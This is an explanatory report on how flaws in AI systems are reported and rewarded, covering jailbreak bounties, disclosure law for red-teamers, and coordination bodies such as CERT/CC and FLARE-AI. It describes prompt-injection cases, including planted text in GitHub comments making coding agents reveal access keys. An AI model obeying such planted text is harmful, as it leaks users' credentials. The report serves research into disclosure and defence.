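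OpenAI runs a similar test, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, in which a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five biology questions without triggering its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

Both companies require testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's testers can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy is reasonable for a method of getting information about biological weapons, but it also means that other developers with similar safeguards can't learn from the results and the public can't tell how many testers tried or how many succeeded. The companies could publish those numbers without revealing any jailbreak.

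Anthropic also invites reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its model Claude Fable 5, though it doesn't promise a reward in the announcement. The company has proposed a five-level scale for ranking them. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they didn't already have, works for many tasks, and is easy to find and use. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

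A common scale would make it easier to decide which jailbreaks deserve payment. However, the developer would probably score them, and it has an interest in a low score.

### What a bounty doesn't buy

Companies mostly pay bounties for single findings that engineers can act on. OpenAI will consider a flaw outside its listed categories only if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Anthropic pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This stops people from splitting one flaw into several reports, but a researcher who spends months explaining the cause may earn no more than someone who found one example in an afternoon.

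The finder also takes most of the financial risk. Suppose a researcher spends six months looking for a universal jailbreak and has a 20% chance of earning $35,000. The expected reward is $7,000, or less if someone else might report the same jailbreak first. A company salary or university grant also pays for searches that find nothing. Chaowei Xiao's three-year university grant for robustness research was worth about 27 times OpenAI's highest safety reward.

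A bounty is an even worse way to pay for a new defence, because a researcher who invents a better training method may have no particular flaw to report. Google's Patch Rewards Program pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, but improving code is much easier for an outsider than redesigning a company's model. OpenAI has paid for some defensive research through separate grants. By March 2025 it had funded 28 security projects, including work on prompt injection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

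The private jailbreak programmes come closer to buying research, because testers attack a particular defence repeatedly. But the testers can only show that the defence fails, so someone still has to build a better one.

So bounties don't solve the underprovision problem, though they are a good way to find mistakes in a finished product.

### EchoLeak and the coding agents

EchoLeak ended fairly well, since Microsoft fixed it and Aim Security then published its research. It's unclear whether Microsoft would pay much for a similar finding today. Its permanent Copilot bounty covers personal accounts, but EchoLeak affected the workplace version. Microsoft ran a bounty for that version in February and March 2026, but only for participants in a hacking event. That bounty offered at most $8,000 for a critical information leak, whether the cause was an ordinary flaw or manipulation of the model.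 Attacks that injected code could earn $30,000. Microsoft sometimes pays for reports outside these programmes under its standard policy, and a security company like Aim may value the publicity more than the money.

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw that he and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had found in three AI agents that help programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot agent. Text planted in a comment or a proposed code change could make an agent reveal the access keys it used. Guan said that Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, but that none of them issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

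Guan reported that Anthropic rated the flaw critical. Anthropic responded that it hadn't designed the tool to resist prompt injection, and added a warning to use it only on trusted code. GitHub treated the problem as a known limitation of its design. The $100 reward is the amount Anthropic's current policy sets for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation, though it seems very small for a critical flaw.

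The warning helps people who read it before installing the tool, but existing users may never look at the documentation again. A CVE number or an advisory could have reached them through the software companies use to track vulnerabilities. This would have been especially useful for Anthropic's and Google's tools, because customers add them to their own projects and choose the settings. EchoLeak got a CVE number even though Microsoft's customers had nothing to install.

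OpenAI's policy is more consistent on this point. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software that it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. A flaw in a coding tool that customers install could therefore get a number, while a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT generally wouldn't. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour. The rule makes sense if CVE numbers are meant to help customers know what to update. But customers may also want to know that a service leaked their data, even if the company has since fixed the flaw.

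### Are some risks part of the product?

Many AI companies argue, much as GitHub did in its reply, that some risks come with a useful feature. For example, an assistant that can read any email can also read one sent by an attacker.

Google makes the argument most clearly in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. It says such risks "are often inherent to product features", so it should often add protections instead of removing the feature. Piao and colleagues took their title from this passage and cite it as an example of how companies justify excluding harmful content. But Google was explaining what it would pay for, and its abuse programme accepted any abuse risk in the services its main bounty covered.

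A company can accept that a risk is inherent and still pay people to find better ways of limiting it, or it can use the same argument to do nothing. Which of these is reasonable depends partly on whether the people exposed to the risk chose it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking first. Anthropic says that users who switch this mode on are responsible if other software then runs those files. That seems fair if the users understand the danger. It would be much less fair to customers whose data leaks because a programmer at another company switched the mode on.

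Anthropic is also working on a broad fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands. It still welcomes reports of these attacks but will probably close many as duplicates. Fixing the whole class of flaw is better than repairing one example after another, but outsiders have less reason to look for such flaws until the fix is ready. Anthropic's policy includes no date for the fix.

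### Too many reports

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated reports, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It still accepts reports about the supply chain for this software, and has promised an update on product vulnerability reports in early 2027.

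In January 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data transfer tool, also ended their bounty because of similar reports, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Intel has suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000, though Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that Intel hasn't confirmed why.

Many reports are correct, which adds to the work of fixing flaws. According to TechRadar, Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's, after it had started using AI to find them.

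This is mostly a side effect of using AI for security, but it could still hurt the security of AI. The same companies have to check reports about their models, and those reports are often harder to check. If one report in 20 is valid, a company spends 20 hours per real flaw when each report takes an hour to check, and 20 days when each needs a day of repeated trials.

Companies have responded by asking people who find flaws to do more of the work. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close false or theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI gives bonuses for reports that help its engineers, and Microsoft pays much less for incomplete ones. These rules should discourage people from submitting whatever a chatbot produces. They also make it harder for ordinary users to report a real problem, such as a chatbot giving a parent the wrong dose of a medicine.

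### Google's plan to publish reports

Google will also publish some of the reports it receives. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that reports are three times as long on average. Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty on or after 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. It will do so at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after paying the reward. Finders can stay anonymous and suggest edits.

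This should give other researchers good examples to learn from, and may show other companies a flaw that their own products share. The effect on AI-specific research is less certain. Google's announcement doesn't mention its separate AI bounty. If the new rule applies to that bounty, flaws that earn less than $10,000 will still be left off the public list. More importantly, the countdown to publication starts only after Google has fixed the flaw. A prompt injection that Google can block only some of the time might never qualify, even though it may be the kind of flaw users most need to know about.

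### Have companies kept their promises?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the White House. One was to offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviour, in new, more powerful AI systems, or to include those systems in their existing bounties. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024.

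Piao and colleagues classify ten of the 16 companies as proactive, and say that eight of those ten, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, cover AI in their disclosure policies. Some companies acted soon after the promise. Microsoft launched its first Copilot bounty on 12 October 2023, and Google extended its abuse bounty to AI the same month. ChatGPT's success had also given both companies reasons to act, so it is hard to know how much the promise influenced them.

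The other two of the ten, OpenAI and the model developer Cohere, sent reports of AI problems to a channel that didn't pay. OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise, because it had run a bounty for ordinary vulnerabilities in its products since April 2023. If the promise also meant paying for reports of unsafe behaviour, OpenAI's private biology programmes partly kept it, but OpenAI had no public programme for such reports until March 2026.

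In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used public evidence to score all 16 companies on the full set of White House promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. A low score could mean a company broke its promises or kept them without saying so publicly.

Companies can easily keep the promise on reporting, because it sets no minimum reward and doesn't require them to fix the flaws people report. To judge whether the promise made products safer, outsiders would need to know how many reports each company received and rejected, how many flaws it fixed, and how long the fixes took. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but that total leaves out rejected reports and doesn't separate AI-specific flaws from ordinary bugs.

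## Can researchers be sued or banned for testing AI systems?

Yes, though a ban is much more likely than a lawsuit. AI companies have closed researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of service. No developer seems to have sued an outside researcher for testing a model in good faith, and no prosecutor seems to have charged a researcher for it, but American law could allow either in some cases.

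Suppose Ana, a university researcher, pays for an ordinary account with a company's hosted chatbot. She tries several hundred jailbreaks to measure how often it will write scam letters aimed at pensioners. She also stores invented notes in a second account of her own and tests whether planted text can make the chatbot leak them. When the company closes both accounts, she opens a third to finish her measurements.

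### Losing the account

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and its terms of service let it close the account of anyone who breaks that policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its safety mitigations, which Ana tries to do hundreds of times.

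A company can ban a researcher without going to court, and it might not give a reason. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. According to the account he wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus, Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

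A ban can disrupt more than one project, because someone who studies chatbots for a living may need the same company's models for all their other work.

### Being sued

Ana also broke a contract when she broke the terms, so the company could sue her for its losses. These would probably be small, because she paid for her accounts and harmed nobody, but defending even a weak case is expensive. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used data from the site to criticise it. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its speech, and X appealed.

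The company could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted. It is a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, in the case of a police sergeant who had looked up a number plate for money. The court ruled that he hadn't broken the Act, even though he had misused the police database, because he was entitled to use that part of the computer. By the same reasoning, Ana's jailbreaks probably don't break it either. She is entitled to use the chatbot, and getting it to write a letter it shouldn't have written didn't give her access to a file that was closed to her. The leaked notes are her own. If her planted text had opened a stranger's notes, the company would have a much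 stronger case.

Ana's third account may be the riskiest part of her test. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that the company Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Breaking Facebook's terms alone wouldn't have been enough. Closing Ana's accounts isn't quite the same as telling her in writing to stop, but she could hardly claim she thought she still had permission.

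American courts have not yet settled how the Act applies to prompts. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival, Pathway Medical, under this and other laws, claiming that Pathway had used prompt injection to obtain its chatbot's hidden instructions. A year earlier, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack" its products, by which it meant using deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. Neither dispute was about safety research, but both companies treated such prompting as a form of unauthorized access.

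### Being prosecuted

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must be working solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. A person who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify.

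Ana's test with the planted text fits this description well. It is less clear whether her jailbreaks do, because a chatbot that writes a fraudulent letter may not have a "security flaw" in the usual sense. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

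The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or stop a company from suing.

### Copyright and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software. Bypassing the measure is illegal even if it doesn't lead to copyright infringement. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office.

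An exemption for good-faith security research already exists, but it wouldn't help Ana much. It covers research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on somebody else's computer if its owner or operator has authorised the work. Ana's chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the company hasn't authorised her research.

In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA for research on AI "trustworthiness", which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. Under the standard in the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), they had to show that section 1201 was more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. Opponents replied that the researchers hadn't identified any technological lock on AI models, according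 to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office, had concluded that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that another official, Suzy Wilson, said the decision wasn't a judgement on the research itself. NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, had supported enabling the research.

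The reasons for the refusal were fairly good news for testers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office said that three common methods don't by themselves break section 1201: using prompt injections or jailbreaks, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Ana has used the first two. A court doesn't have to agree with the Copyright Office, but she could cite its view if the company threatened her. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model's biases could still be liable.

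So opening a third account probably doesn't violate copyright law, but it may violate computer-crime law. An exemption from section 1201 wouldn't have changed that or restored Ana's account.

In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The office has sorted the other requests into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December 2026. Its summary doesn't list them all, so it's unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research.

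### Britain and the European Union

British law is harder on testers. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing the access is unauthorised, punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. Prosecutors must consider whether a case is in the public interest, which should protect someone like Ana, but they decide this only after she has taken the risk. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards.

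In the European Union, each country writes its own criminal law within limits set by a 2013 directive. The directive's introduction says breaking terms of service shouldn't be the only basis for a prosecution, which would help Ana. A later cybersecurity directive encourages governments not to prosecute researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, provided they do no more than necessary, report quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's agreement. Portugal added a similar protection in late 2025. How well these laws protect researchers depends on their wording. A model clause from five government agencies protects a researcher who makes a "good-faith effort to comply", but a Latvian draft leaves intent out of its operative text,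 according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models who sign the safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, in court or by technical means such as a ban, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

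That is stronger than most voluntary promises, and the 30-day limit is much shorter than the 90 days many security researchers allow. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Each company that signs also chooses its own evaluators, using criteria it must publish. Ana, who only bought an account, probably doesn't count as one.

### Has fear stopped any research?

The evidence that companies have banned researchers is good, but there isn't much of it. Southen published his results and named the company. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and cite his case. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that people had lost accounts "in many companies and cases", but he didn't name them. Nobody seems to have counted the bans, or compared them with the number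 of researchers who tested the same products without trouble.

It is even harder to show that fear of a ban or lawsuit stopped someone from starting research. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delayed projects, shared results only with close contacts, or chose milder attacks to avoid trouble. These accounts come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, so they show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

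Hundreds of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect testers. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, argued that so many signatures showed researchers were very likely holding back. But people sign letters for many reasons, and signing this one took little effort. Boucher, an independent tester, told the Copyright Office that the lack of legal protection had "a real chilling effect" on work like his, though he had gone ahead with the test he described. The Librarian based the decision partly on a lack of evidence that section 1201 deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

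Evidence from ordinary software security is a little better. In a survey published in 2016 by a working group that NTIA convened, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw. This suggests that the threat may discourage reporting more than research, since a company can't respond with a legal threat to a report it never receives.

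Researchers have also published thousands of papers on attacks, so the threat of lawsuits or bans hasn't stopped the field, but those papers can't show which projects nobody tried. A survey could ask researchers which studies they dropped and why. It would be more convincing if it included people who had never signed a letter on the subject.

### Promises from companies

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that companies promise not to sue researchers for good-faith work that follows the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Both would cover safety research in general, including attempts to get any output that a company's usage policy forbids, so Ana's fraudulent letters would qualify as well as her leaked notes.

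The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that a company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith. A company angered by the research may not judge it fairly. The paper also says that promises not to sue or ban researchers should hold even when the research "exposes a company to criticism". Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

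HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into a standard statement, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim over the authorised work. Adopters can show a banner on their HackerOne profiles.

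HackerOne did not name any companies that had adopted the safe harbour when it announced it. It listed customers, including Anthropic and Goldman Sachs, but each customer has to adopt the safe harbour separately. Testers can check for the banner to see whether a customer has done so.

The promise covers only AI systems the adopter owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the bank can promise not to sue Ana, but the model's developer can still ban the account she uses. People whose data leaks can still sue her, and prosecutors can still charge her. But the bank's permission would help her in court, because it is hard to convict someone of unauthorised access to a computer when its owner authorised the access.

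### What two policies say

Anthropic and IBM both develop language models and promise some protection to outside testers, but the wording of each policy could cause problems for someone like Ana.

IBM (2025) defines good-faith research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department. The department says researchers must try to avoid harm to individuals or the public, but IBM's version reads "individuals, the public, and IBM". IBM presumably means damage to its computers, but a researcher might wonder whether an embarrassing paper also counts as harm.

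Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, requires testers to act "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability they can report, and to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. This rule is sensible for an ordinary bug, but it could make Ana stop after a single leak, before she had measured how often the planted text works. A policy written for AI should explicitly let testers repeat an attack often enough to measure its success rate.

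Anthropic also asks testers to notify it before revealing a vulnerability, but says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is much better than demanding silence, although the passages CyberScoop quotes don't include a deadline like the one in the EU's code.

Both definitions are about security. Ana could probably rely on either for her planted text if her testing followed the other rules, but she would have trouble arguing that they cover letters that swindle pensioners.

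### Telling a tester from an attacker

Companies have a good reason to limit testing, because researchers look like criminals in their logs. Suppose that 1,000 accounts send a chatbot hundreds of jailbreaks in a month, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If the company bans all 1,000, it makes the right decision for 98% of them. If it spares everyone who claims to be a researcher, the other 980 will soon claim to be researchers too.

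This is a strong argument against letting testers exempt themselves from automatic bans, but a much weaker one against promising not to sue, because a company can investigate who Ana is and what she did before it goes to court. A criminal gains nothing from a promise that covers only good-faith research. Companies would therefore lose little by offering the legal safe harbour, even if they think the technical one is too risky.

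For the technical safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. A university would know who the researcher was, and the researcher could lose their job for misusing the access. The company could still monitor the account, but it would no longer choose its own critics, whereas OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers. This would do little for people without a university to vouch for them, such as Southen, and it would give criminals a new reason to steal professors' passwords.

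Their other suggestion is a transparent way for anyone to appeal a ban. The company could keep its automatic bans. Ana would lose her accounts for a while, explain what she had been doing and, if the company believed her, get them back. She then wouldn't need the third account, which was her biggest legal risk. But someone would have to read the appeals, including those from the 980 accounts that were rightly banned, and companies already struggle to check the flaw reports they receive.

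## Who warns the other developers when a flaw affects them too?

Often nobody does. Someone who finds a transferable flaw, meaning one that affects several developers' models or products, usually reports it to one company, and that company has little reason to help its rivals. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

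The finder may not realise that anyone else needs to know. Lauren McIlvenny directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT/CC. She told the university that people who spot a problem in one model aren't checking whether other vendors' products share it. But the researchers who copied part of OpenAI's models also warned the other companies they knew to be vulnerable. A finder with less time or fewer contacts might have stopped at OpenAI.

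### Twelve places to send a report

AI researchers sometimes asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. The table gives the results for the twelve reporting systems in their survey.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Coordinates with other organisations? | Allows public disclosure? |
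|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
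| Mozilla's 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the twelve allow anonymous reports. Eight, including three that belong to AI developers, coordinate with other organisations, but a developer can work with a bounty platform or a government agency without telling its rivals about a flaw.

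A researcher who wants to warn Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a prompt injection, and to tell CERT/CC and MITRE, would have to fill in at least 45 required fields in all if she used OpenAI's Bugcrowd form. Much of the information would be the same on each form, so she might reasonably give up after the first.

Longer forms can save time later because the recipient has fewer questions to ask, but even these often omit details engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues they need to know the model's version, where the user was, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms collect only the model's name, or leave the finder to mention the rest in a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients said was critical for deciding what to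 handle first.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from coordinators, incident databases, bounty platforms and other groups. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted detail. Security professionals wanted reports that fit existing systems such as CVE. Child-safety experts worried that a finder might send illegal images as evidence, and only one of the twelve systems gave any guidance on this.

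### One form for all of them

Longpre and colleagues' solution was FLARE-AI, a website with a single form for reporting any flaw in any AI system. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The first two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting an accident doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker. If the third answer is yes, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material, since even possessing it may be a crime. Everyone else must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30.

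FLARE-AI then produces a report in JSON-LD, a standard format that labels information so other organisations' software can read it. The finder can download the report and handle it privately, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. If the finder names an affected model, FLARE-AI adds its developer and other suitable recipients to the distribution list. By default, the site doesn't keep a copy of the report.

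This should save a lot of typing, but it only partly solves the problem of transferable flaws. If the finder has tested one company's model and names only that one, the software can't detect that three other models leak notes too. Someone still has to test the other models, or guess that they might be affected and send their developers the report.

Sending a report more widely also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the details, sending the report to 30 of them would carry a 26% chance of at least one leak. For a flaw that nobody can fix yet, it would probably be better to send the full details to the affected developers and one coordinator, and a vaguer warning to everyone else.

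CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of those involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. It helps to have recipients who have agreed to receive reports, but that agreement doesn't commit them to replying or fixing the flaws.

There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or repaired. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the designers made changes. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research, and no figures on the site's use since its launch seem to be public. The most useful figures would be how many affected developers hear about each transferable flaw and how much time passes between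 the first developer hearing and the last.

### A report's route through Carnegie Mellon

The made-up researcher who found that assistants built on four developers' models leak private notes would say that the flaw hasn't harmed anyone but that somebody could misuse it. She would then name the models she tested and choose CERT/CC as a recipient.

FLARE-AI would send her report to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where CERT/CC receives reports and works on them with vendors. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) would review it. Carnegie Mellon University set up AISIRT in 2023 to respond to threats involving AI and study how to reduce them. If the reviewers thought the report warranted it, they would contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models.

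A coordinator's staff can ask every vendor whether its product has the flaw, which neither the finder nor the first developer would do. McIlvenny calls this "cross-platform examination". The staff can also issue CVE numbers and publish a vulnerability note, a public page that describes the flaw and records the vendors' responses.

CERT/CC has already warned developers about jailbreaks that affect more than one company. Its vulnerability note (Cullen, 2025) describes two that worked on several companies' chatbots, one reported by David Kuszmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. According to CERT/CC's own list, it notified the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 6 March 2025 and published the note on 25 April. The note lists DeepSeek as not affected. Several affected companies sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks.

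Most of the big companies' public bounties would have paid nothing for these jailbreaks, yet CERT/CC treated them as flaws that several vendors needed to fix. It also contacted a company that turned out not to be affected, but making sure was worth that small inconvenience.

Kuszmar had earlier reported a jailbreak that concerned only ChatGPT. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, and its record of OpenAI's response is dated 45 days later, by which time OpenAI had mitigated the flaw (Cullen, 2025). DeepSeek heard about the other jailbreaks 50 days before publication, so involving several companies doesn't seem to have added much delay, although some of them may have heard earlier.

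Coordination could add more delay when the flaw is harder to block. CISA, which sponsors VINCE, aims for the agency, the vendors and the finder to disclose simultaneously, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. This stops one company from revealing the flaw while its competitors' customers are still exposed. But if each of four developers had a 70% chance of being ready within 45 days, independently of the others, the chance that all four would be ready would be only 24%. If any weren't ready, the coordinator would have to choose between leaving their users exposed to a published attack and keeping everyone else uninformed. CERT/CC can publish without a vendor's agreement, but it can't make the vendor change its model.

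### Industry sharing and public databases

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Such an agreement gives a company more reason to warn its rivals, because it can expect warnings from them later. Warning each other directly is also much faster than waiting for a paper.

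Outsiders can't tell how well this works, since the Forum doesn't publish what its members tell each other. A member could share only the flaws its rivals would soon discover anyway. The Forum concentrates on risks to public safety and national security, so a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons is much more likely to qualify for sharing than a prompt injection that leaks someone's notes. Developers outside the Forum, including DeepSeek, have to learn about flaws some other way, and so do the thousands of companies that build products on members' models.

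MITRE collects incidents alongside ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques. Since 2024 it has also run a scheme in which organisations share accounts of attacks with the victim's name removed. Anonymity deals with the fear of embarrassment, because a bank can describe how somebody fooled its fraud detector without its customers learning which bank it was. The report may still take a while to write, because MITRE's form has 53 fields. Such an account would help a security team plan its defences even months later, but a developer with an unpatched flaw needs a warning sooner.

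Any developer, including one outside the Frontier Model Forum, can read two public databases for free. The nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which accepts reports of vulnerabilities and hazards. People mostly use the second, the AI Incident Database, to look up harm that has already happened.

But in the survey, neither database coordinated with other organisations, so a developer would have to look for the entry on its own. Publishing an entry before the affected companies have had time to respond could also help attackers. The databases are therefore better for learning from old flaws than for warning about new ones.

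Even a developer who looks may miss an entry if it names only the underlying model. Such an entry also won't alert someone who buys an email assistant without knowing which model it uses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), two of them from AVID's parent organisation, argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that people who test AI pay too much attention to individual models and too little to the larger systems around them.

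### Does Gold Eagle handle flaws in models?

On 14 July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the defence department. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving vulnerabilities and deciding which were most urgent.

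The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is mostly meant to use AI to improve software security. The June executive order, as published by the White House, told officials to create an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", check them and help distribute patches. That clause doesn't mention flaws in models. Officials told reporters that they would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find the vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

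Gold Eagle could still accept a report of a flaw in a model, because it uses CERT/CC's VINCE system, which already takes reports about models. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

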